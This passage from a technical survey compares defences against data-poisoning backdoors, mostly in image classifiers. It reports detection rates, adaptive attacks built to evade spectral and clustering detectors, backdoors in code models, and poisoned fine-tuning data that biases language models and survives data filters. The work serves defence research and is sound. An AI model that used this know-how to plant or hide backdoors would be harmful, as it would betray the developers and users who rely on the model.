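If the means of the clean and poisoned examples are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, there is a threshold such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples score below it. The required distance grows quickly as poison becomes rarer.

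| Poison fraction in the class | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |

Poison increases the variance along the line between the clean and poisoned averages by ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between them. At the distance in the condition, this increase is nearly 6σ². The clean examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, so v must point roughly along that line. When poison is rarer, the groups have to be further apart to add the same variance.

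The proof also holds for data with any distribution. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/s² of any distribution lies more than s standard deviations from the mean. To guarantee that no more than 1% of the clean examples fall beyond the threshold, the defender has to set it 10 standard deviations from the mean.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose 1% of a class is poisoned, both groups follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction, and their averages are only 6σ apart. With enough data, v still points from one group to the other. A threshold 3σ from the overall average would put about 0.3% of the clean examples and 0.2% of the poisoned ones on the wrong side. This meets the definition of separation, even though the averages are only a quarter as far apart as the condition requires. Tran and colleagues also did not try to find the smallest constant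 that works.

The condition helps explain the method, but a defender can't check it on a dataset, because measuring the distance between the groups requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The lemma also assumes unlimited data. The version for finite datasets replaces the 6 with a 10, so at 5% poison the groups must be about 14σ apart. Removing the top 1.5ε also isn't guaranteed to catch all the poison above the threshold, because nearly as many clean examples as poisoned ones could score above it.

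### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes. They added 250 poisoned images to one class, equal to 5% of its original size. Each was a picture from another class with a small mark and the wrong label. The table shows eight attacks, ordered by how well the network had learned the backdoor. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data assigned triggered images to the target class.

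| Target class | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

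Retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the clean network's in every case. The 8.3% success rate for one of the cat attacks therefore reflects ordinary misclassification rather than a surviving backdoor. Accuracy on normal test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

The method found more of the poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor better. In the weakest attack, it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, a recall of 77%, but those 57 were too few to keep the backdoor working. An attack that needed fewer examples might still have worked.

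For two other attacks, the researchers measured how poison changed the top singular value, which measures how widely the embeddings spread along v. Adding aeroplanes labelled "bird" raised it from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding cars labelled "cat" raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest singular value rose much less, from 1,116 to 1,207 for the birds and from 892 to 1,031 for the cats, so one direction had become much more prominent than the rest. With these two triggers, 10% poison was enough for an attack success rate of around 90%, but 5% wasn't.

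A class with more natural variety should be harder to clean, so the researchers merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added poisoned cars, again at 5%. The method removed every poisoned car in all four versions of this test, and the attack success rate fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%.

These results depend on choosing a good layer. Several later layers worked, but Tran and colleagues reported results for the one where the method removed the most poison on average. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't choose a layer that way.

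### When natural variation hides the poison

The method looks in the wrong direction if clean examples vary more along some other line than the poison does along its own. Suppose the clean dots on the sheet of paper have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally, perhaps because of lighting, and 1 vertically. Poison makes up 5% of the dots, has the same spread, and lies 8 units higher. The horizontal variance is 100, and the vertical variance is

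1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 8² ≈ 4.

The direction v is now horizontal, and the two groups have identical distributions along it. Removing the dots with the top 7.5% of scores would catch only about 7.5% of the poison, the same as removing dots at random, even though the poison is 8 standard deviations from the clean average in the vertical direction.

Whitening makes the poison detectable by rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In this example, the defender divides horizontal positions by 10 and leaves vertical positions unchanged. The horizontal variance falls to 1 while the vertical variance is still about 4, so v becomes vertical and the poisoned dots get the highest scores.

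The defender needs to know how the clean data varies to do this. SCAn, which rescales embeddings in a similar way, learns it from trusted data. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, instead estimated it from the suspect data with robust statistics, which limit how much a small fraction of bad examples can change an estimate. SPECTRE works in four steps:

1. It reduces the embeddings to their k directions of greatest variation. The CIFAR-10 embeddings had 4,096 dimensions but only 5,000 clean examples per class, too few to estimate a full covariance reliably.
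2. It computes a robust average μ̂ and a robust covariance Σ̂, which are meant to describe the clean examples alone.
3. It whitens each reduced embedding h, giving h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. It computes a quantum-entropy (QUE) score for each example and removes the examples with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones.

The QUE score uses several directions at once, in case the poison isn't confined to one. If C is the covariance of the whitened embeddings, poison included, and λ is its largest variance in any direction, then

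QUE score = h̃ᵀQh̃ ÷ trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I) ÷ (λ − 1)).

The matrix Q gives each direction a weight. If the estimates are good, a direction without poison has a variance of about 1 after whitening and gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. The direction with the most extra variance gets e^α, which is about 55 at the researchers' setting of α = 4, and a direction with half as much extra variance gets e² ≈ 7. With α = 0, all directions count equally, and with a very large α, only the top one counts, as in spectral signatures.

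The covariance has to be robust because the ordinary one includes the vertical spread that the poison causes. Whitening with the ordinary covariance therefore brings the variance to 1 in every direction, which hides the poison again. In a 50-dimensional version of the example, the squared length of a poisoned embedding would then be only about 1.4 standard deviations above the clean average.

To test this, Hayase and colleagues compared three versions of their method on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

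| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Faint wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Faint wave pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

### Results with SPECTRE, and a later failure

The next table gives the same study's attack success rates after retraining. The clustering method was a version of activation clustering with an added advantage, because the researchers used their knowledge of the poison to choose which cluster to remove images from.

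| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Faint wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Faint wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |
| Faint wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

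With 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, using spectral signatures was worse than doing nothing, because the method removed mostly clean images and so increased the share of poison in the class. With 250 images, it also did far worse than in the experiments by Tran and colleagues. Hayase and colleagues built their network to match Tran and colleagues' network, so the difference probably comes from the triggers.

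SPECTRE also removed all the poison in nine clean-label tests, with 62 to 250 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed all of it in two of the nine and less than a quarter in the others. In further tests where the poison didn't all lie along one direction, SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% or less, while spectral signatures mostly failed.

No fixed number of dimensions k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. With k = 100, the average was 86.8% and the worst case was 4%. Weak poison often lay outside the first few directions, but keeping too many directions made the covariance estimate unreliable. Hayase and colleagues therefore tried many values of k and kept the one with the highest average QUE score after whitening. This selection doesn't require knowing which examples are poisoned, and it raised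 the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. They also used the score to identify the poisoned class, and were correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

These tests all used one dataset, and the researchers gave each defence the number of poisoned images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), a later study by other researchers, found that SPECTRE's accuracy varied between datasets. In a test on CIFAR-10, it couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples, even though the researchers made its task easier by running it only on the target class. They concluded that it was not a reliable defence against their attack. Dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, is an unusual setting, so the failure may not apply to ordinary training data.

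### A weaker condition, and poison that gets through

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved a guarantee for SPECTRE's kind of filter. They assumed that clean and poisoned embeddings both follow bell curves, and that the poisoned ones are less spread out in every direction once whitened. The distance between the averages, measured after whitening, must then be at least

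c√(ln(1/ε) + ξ),

where ξ is an upper limit, below 1, on the variance of the poison after whitening. The proof shows that a suitable constant c exists but doesn't give its value.

As the poison rate falls from 5% to 0.01%, this distance increases less than twofold, compared with 22-fold for the condition on spectral signatures. But the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε³, a 125-million-fold increase over the same range, and with the square of the number of dimensions. For very rare poison, the second guarantee may therefore require more data than anyone has.

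In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. The filter therefore had to work on a summary from each device, in this case average embeddings. With 15% of the devices malicious, the attack success rate at the end of training was 99% on a set of handwritten characters and 76% on CIFAR-10, even though SPECTRE ran throughout. It removed much of the poison in each round, but the model gradually learned the backdoor from what was left.

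Training a second model on the filtered data and stopping early, before it could learn the backdoor, gave much better results. This model checked every input that the main model assigned to the target class. The attack success rate fell to 0.7% on the characters and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE was still the filter, so the improvement came from limiting how long the model trained on the poison that got through.

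### Which settings work for code models

Spectral signatures are also a common defence for code models (language models trained on program code). Defenders of these models usually score examples on the top k directions instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual settings, k = 10 and removal of 1.5 times the poison fraction, were good choices.

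The task was to write a short summary of a Python function. After poisoning, the trigger made the model claim that the function loads safely from disk. Le and colleagues tried three types of trigger, each at poison fractions of 1%, 5% and 10%. For each of these nine attacks, they tested all 28 combinations of seven values of k from 1 to 50, two removal percentages (10% and 15%), and embeddings from two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. Without a defence, every attack had a 100% success rate. The table compares the usual settings with the best ones they found.

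| Trigger | Poison fraction | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied by a grammar | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied by a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varied by a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted to each function | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
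| Adapted to each function | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues count six attacks for which the usual settings weren't the best, though for one of them the attack success rate was 0% either way. They chose the best settings by retraining a model for each setting and measuring the attack success rate, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

The clearest pattern was at 1% poison, where the attack success rate averaged 10.8% for settings with k of 10 or more and 97.8% for those with k of 3 or less. This fits SPECTRE's finding that weak poison often lies outside the first few directions. At 5% and 10% poison, small values of k did slightly better on average, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Removing 15% of the data also worked better on average than removing 10% (67% attack success versus 78%). Even 10% is ten times the amount of poison at the 1%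 level, which probably made those attacks easier to stop.

Choosing k this way requires a rough idea of the poison fraction. Le and colleagues suggest looking for an unexpectedly high test score, which only works if the test data contains poison too. On test data poisoned at the same rate as the training data, their models' summary-quality scores rose from 17.7 for a clean model to about 26 at 10% poison, but changed little at 1%.

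CodeBERT's embeddings worked better against the fixed and grammar-based triggers, while CodeT5's worked better against the adapted one. Natural variation may have affected these results too. With CodeBERT at 5% poison, the poisoned functions that the method missed averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those it caught. With CodeT5, however, the missed functions were shorter than the caught ones.

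Le and colleagues also found that recall was a poor guide to whether the defence had worked. Across all the settings, its rank correlation with the reduction in attack success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of kept examples that were clean, so they recommend using that share instead. But at a single poison fraction, both measures depend almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the method missed, and they should rank the settings in nearly the same order. This makes it hard to explain why the reported correlations at 5% poison were so different, at −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share. Both measures also require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they are more useful to researchers than to defenders.

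A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the attack success rate for two triggers, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%, but left it at 100% for the fixed trigger. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they come from only a few examples. In every case, more than 99.9% of the examples left after filtering were clean.

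## When poisoned examples do not stand out

Clustering and spectral methods both depend on latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's internal representations. When these methods failed in the experiments so far, it was mostly because the poison was rare, the clean data varied widely or the settings were wrong. An attacker who knows about the methods may also be able to plant a backdoor whose poisoned examples don't form a separate group.

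### Six earlier attacks and two adaptive ones

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested four detectors against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, about 0.3% of the training set, and the attacker controlled only the data. Six attacks came from earlier work, and the other two were adaptive attacks that the researchers designed to defeat detectors based on latent separability.

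The table shows each detector's recall, with the attack success rate before any filtering and after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
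| Image-specific trigger (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Image-specific trigger (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive, blended picture | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive, patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

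SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the six earlier attacks and only 0.2% of the clean images. It removed 7% of the poison from one of the two adaptive attacks and none from the other, and both backdoors still worked after retraining.

Activation clustering failed even without an adaptive attacker. It found none of the poison in two of the six earlier attacks and about a third in three others. Since the figures are averages over three runs, a recall near one third probably means it found almost all the poison in one run and none in the other two. In the two attacks where it found no poison, it flagged no clean images either, so it apparently never marked any class as suspicious.

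Recall was again a poor guide to whether a defence had worked. Spectral signatures removed 64% of the poison in the ISSBA attack, and the attack success rate fell to 1.1%. They removed 88% in the Dynamic attack and 94% in the clean-label attack, but those attacks still succeeded 72% and 41% of the time, respectively.

Qi and colleagues also used the silhouette score to measure how far apart the poisoned and clean images of the target class were. The six earlier attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the adaptive ones scored 0.11 and 0.09. A model can therefore respond reliably to a trigger even when the poisoned training images do not form a separate cluster.

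The detectors did much better against the adaptive attacks, however, when the researchers raised the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,000. They suggest that a pattern repeated often enough becomes statistically prominent, and the model then learns a strong signal for it. Using very few images wasn't enough to hide an ordinary attack. With only 50 poisoned images in the blended-picture attack, SPECTRE still found 84% of the poison and reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 9%.

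Qi and colleagues also fitted a support vector machine, using labels showing which examples were poisoned, to find the flat boundary that best separated the poisoned embeddings from the clean ones. The two groups still differed, though they lay much closer together than in the earlier attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels, so this isn't a working detector. The result leaves open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make the two groups indistinguishable. According to Qi and colleagues, attackers who control the training process have already done so.

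How clearly poisoned and clean embeddings separate also depends on how the developer trains the model. Tang and colleagues found that the two overlapped for source-specific backdoors. Qi and colleagues saw a clear gap for the same kind of attack when they trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images. A developer might therefore detect the poison in a dataset under one training recipe but miss it in the same dataset under another.

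### When the whole dataset is poisoned

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned fine-tuning data that gives a language model a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They measured the effect by giving the model 50 variants of the request "Name your favourite …" and counting how often it named the subject.

After training on 20,000 poisoned examples about Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 74% and Gemma-4-12B 6%. When the subject was Catholicism, Qwen named it 12% of the time, Llama 40% and Gemma 38%. Models trained on matching clean data never named either.

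The researchers report that the behaviour survived 11 defences applied to the data, although one of these appears to be a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and another used a language model to judge the examples. Each also had a stronger version, in which the word filter used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference and the judge received a full description of the attack. These filters stopped more conventional poisoning attacks, but none consistently stopped this one. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't reliably remove the behaviour either.

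Four of the other defences worked on embeddings: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest. All four look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, but the main datasets were 100% poisoned, so their failure is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. A filter that removes 15% of such a dataset has 100% precision and 15% recall, whatever its scores measure, and the remaining data is still all poisoned.

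The embeddings also came from a general sentence encoder that had never trained on the poisoned data, unlike the models that activation clustering and spectral methods normally use. Draganov and colleagues therefore didn't test whether the fine-tuned model's own embeddings would have revealed anything.

The last of the 11 defences is more informative about individual examples. The researchers trained a classifier to sort examples into five classes, one clean and four with different target subjects. Even with correctly labelled training data, it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Keeping only the examples it classified as clean did not stop the attack.

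A classifier this weak can't sort individual examples, but it might still be useful on a whole batch. Over 2,000 examples, an accuracy of 30% would be about 11 standard errors above chance. A defender with clean data from the same source might therefore be able to tell that a batch had changed, but not which examples to remove. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the whole distribution, keeping records of where the data came from, and auditing the trained model. In their tests, audits sometimes detected the attack but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

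The poison fraction mattered more here than for the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. If this holds more widely, the attack mainly threatens developers who get most of a fine-tuning dataset from one untrustworthy supplier.

### One dataset, two histories

The adaptive attacks show that latent separability can fail. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that no detector can work without some assumption about the clean data or the attack.

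To adapt their example of cats in hats, suppose a dataset of animal photographs includes 100 cats wearing hats. In one case, the owners dressed up their cats and uploaded the pictures. In the other, an attacker edited hats onto ordinary cat pictures, producing exactly the same files. Either way, the trained model may treat a hat as a sign of a cat. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

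Real datasets contain features that act like backdoor triggers even though nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made models more likely to label them as deer.

Robust statistics, from which spectral methods borrow, handles this problem by assuming that clean data has a certain shape, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. Defences therefore rely on other assumptions, and an attacker can try to violate each of them. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, which may be false for clean-label poison.

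Another group of defences guarantees that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the result, without trying to find those examples. This requires the model to do well using only features that appear in many clean examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because models also need rare features to be accurate. In practice, these guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples unless the developer accepts a less accurate model.

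### Searching for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a hat. To define its strength, they consider models trained on random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average margin by which these models favour the given label on examples with the feature, when k other examples with the feature were in the training data. Then

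strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the gain from one more such example.

If an attack with p poisoned examples works, g must be low at k = 0 and high at k = p, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. For instance, if the margin rises from −4 to 4 over 100 poisoned examples, the average strength is 0.08. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

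The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector has to consider all possible groups of examples. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset, then fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, to predict the margin on each example z:

margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over the training examples i that the model saw.

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including example i helps the model fit z, much like an influence score. For a group G of examples that share a feature,

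strength ≈ average, over z in G, of (mean weight from the rest of the dataset subtracted from mean weight from G).

A group of training examples is strong when its members help the model fit one another much more than other examples do. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if the trigger is strong enough compared with the error in the datamodels, the poisoned examples are the strongest group of their size.

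Commercial software took several days to find that group exactly, and the defender would also have to know its size. The researchers used a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover. They started from a random group, swapped examples in and out as long as this raised the total, and repeated the search 1,000 times for each of several sizes. Examples that often ended up in the final groups got high scores. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset (20% in one test) and retrained.

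The experiments used eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the retrained model correctly labeled images with the trigger, so higher figures are better. Self-paced learning is an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. SPECTRE has no result for two of the attacks.

| Labels | Poison fraction | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
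|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | – | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | – | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct, simpler attack | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
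| Correct, simpler attack | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature method worked in every case, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Self-paced learning did slightly better against six attacks but clearly worse against the last. SPECTRE did poorly here, although it almost completely stopped the six earlier attacks in Qi and colleagues' work. The same detector can therefore perform very differently even against attacks that aren't adaptive.

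The assumption failed at first for the second attack in the table. At 5% poison, a random half of the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and training on a few more or fewer made no difference to the models. The backdoor's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the backdoor was highly effective. Feature strength calculated from the true poisoned group gave an AUROC of only 60.9%, compared with at least 97% for the other attacks. Training the models on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

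Even if g must rise steeply somewhere, the defender may not measure it there. Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender could try several fractions, but each requires training a new set of models, and even one set of 100,000 is feasible only for small networks.

The search returns a strongest group even when nobody has poisoned the data, and the method doesn't show whether that group comes from an attack or from an ordinary feature like the deer antlers.

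### Triggers that nobody planted

A wider search suggests that features like the antlers and tennis balls are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* covers 56 models that researchers downloaded from public sources and presumed to be free of poison. They looked for natural backdoors, meaning fixed changes to an input that make the model misclassify it without changing what a person would see in it. Every model had at least one, and the researchers found 315 in total. Existing tools for detecting planted backdoors found at most 65.

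Some natural triggers were surprisingly effective, although no one had planted them. For one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved about 94% of the 50,000 validation images into a single class. The researchers compared it with a planted trigger that covered 4.6%. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

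The researchers attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data and partly to the network's design and training. They found the triggers by searching each trained model for inputs that would fool it, so a natural trigger, unlike the antlers, need not correspond to a particular group of training examples. The results therefore don't measure how often a detector of poisoned examples would raise a false alarm, but they show that finding a working trigger in a model is weak evidence of poisoning.

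Someone who only wants a safe model may not need to know where a trigger came from. In the same study, retraining models on inputs containing the triggers removed the weaknesses and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. But retraining doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust a data supplier.

### Comparing the suspect data with a clean version

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that if poisoning works, a defender can detect it. This looks like the opposite of what Khaddaj and colleagues concluded. The paper's method, the Conformal Separability Test, compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on suspect data.

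The test uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single guess. For an input x and a possible label y, the defender computes how badly the pair fits the model, and does the same for a set of reference examples. Then

p(x, y) = share of the reference examples that fit no better than x does with label y.

The plausible labels are those with p above a threshold ε. If the reference examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the true label is among the plausible labels with probability at least 1 − ε.

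The defender computes one p-value with the clean model and another with the suspect model, takes the smaller of the two for each label, and keeps the largest result:

score(x) = max over y of min(p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y)).

If the score is no higher than ε, no label is plausible under both models, and the defender flags the input. For a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the clean model might give p-values of 0.80 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "speed limit", while the suspect model gives 0.03 and 0.90. The smaller p-value is 0.03 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "speed limit". The score is the larger of these two, 0.03, so the defender flags the photograph if ε is 0.05. Without the sticker, both models would give "stop sign" a high p-value, so the score would be high.

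The proof depends on how the paper defines an effective attack. An attack counts as effective on an input if the clean model considers the attacker's label implausible and the poisoned model considers it the only plausible one. The two sets of labels then can't overlap, so the test flags the input. Esfandiari and colleagues also show that two independent clean datasets would rarely disagree this completely. The probability is at most

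1 − (1 − ε)²,

or 9.75% for a threshold of 5%. They present their result as a limit on missed attacks, but this formula limits how often clean inputs cause an alarm. What rules out missed attacks is the definition of "effective".

The main experiments trained image classifiers on clean data and on data with a patch trigger, then tested them on 500 new images with the trigger and 500 without it. The table gives results for a threshold of 5%.

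| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 72.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 98.3% | 0% |

Detection improved as the attack became more successful, which the theory predicts. The poison rates can understate how many different images were poisoned, because the researchers chose new images to poison in every epoch. A rate of 0.002% is one CIFAR-10 image at a time, but over 200 epochs the model could have seen up to 200 different poisoned images. In ordinary data poisoning, the dataset is fixed before training starts.

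Even when both CIFAR-10 models were trained on clean data, the test flagged 9.8% of the triggered images, apparently because the clean model assigned no label a high probability for them.

The researchers also tried a clean-label attack that aims to change the label of one particular image. It worked in 35 of 100 trials. At a threshold of 15%, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

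### Why the two results are compatible

Esfandiari and colleagues appear to disagree with Khaddaj and colleagues only because the two papers make different assumptions about the defender. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a defender who has only the suspect dataset and knows nothing about what clean data should look like. Esfandiari and colleagues also give the defender a clean version of the data, which is a strong assumption about the clean distribution.

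In the cat example, suppose the defender also has last year's dataset, from the same source and known to be clean. If last year's cats wore hats too, both models associate hats with cats, and adding a hat to a picture of a dog causes no disagreement. If the hats appear only in the new data, the models disagree and the test raises an alarm. But it would also raise an alarm if dressing up cats had become fashionable since last year. The test detects changes in the data that affect predictions, but as with a distribution-shift monitor, the defender still has to find out why the data changed.

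The test also differs from the detectors in earlier sections because it flags inputs, and the experiments used new images instead of searching the training set for poisoned ones. The defender therefore needs an input with the trigger to expose a backdoor. The theory covers only classifiers with a fixed list of labels, which excludes a language model that writes whole answers. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an attack leaves out some kinds of poisoning, including adding new examples to a dataset instead of altering existing ones. They also don't know how much clean data the test requires.

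Where it applies, though, the test doesn't depend on latent separability. The adaptive attacks that evaded SPECTRE still changed how the model classified triggered images, and a clean model would probably have classified them differently. Esfandiari and colleagues didn't try those attacks, so this remains a prediction.

### Staying hidden and surviving repair

An attacker who avoids detection may still fail if the developer repairs the model as a precaution. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured how the attacker's risks of being detected and of having the backdoor removed by repair change with the number of poisoned images. They tried to identify backdoored models, not poisoned training examples, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the recall of SPECTRE or activation clustering.

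One detector first makes a repaired copy of the suspect model, using a small amount of trusted data. For each class, it then searches for a trigger that makes the original model choose that class but leaves the copy's answers correct. The comparison helps distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones, which are weaknesses that exist without poisoning. An older detector, Neural Cleanse, often found triggers that had nothing to do with the attack, including one that looked like an aeroplane. The original and the repaired copy should share most natural weaknesses, so a trigger that fools only the original is more suspicious.

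The table shows results for a small patch trigger with wrong labels. The AUROC measures how well the detector separated backdoored models from clean ones.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 96% |

With five poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 attack was fairly effective and almost undetectable, but backdoors made with few images were easier to remove. The repair method fine-tunes the model on trusted data while pushing its embeddings away from their old positions. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, removing a backdoor made with 10 poisoned images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing one made with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. Adding more poisoned images therefore makes a backdoor harder to remove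 but also easier to detect.

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested the two adaptive attacks from Qi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with 50 poisoned images, the detection AUROC was 65% for one and 73% for the other, too low to rely on. Repair reduced both attack success rates from at least 94% to zero. On ImageNet, with 4,000 poisoned images, the AUROC was 95% and 100%, but repair needed more trusted data. The attacks still succeeded 44% and 48% of the time with 1% trusted data, and 5% and 3% of the time with 2.5%. So attacks that leave no clear group in the embeddings can still be detectable in the model's behaviour, or repair can remove them without detecting them first.

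The researchers also designed an adaptive data-poisoning attack. Its success rate was still at least 35% after repair, but the detector usually caught it. None of the data-poisoning attacks they tried was both hard to detect and hard to remove, but they varied the number of poisoned images much more thoroughly than the type of trigger. The ImageNet results also come from only a few models, because training each one took a lot of computation.

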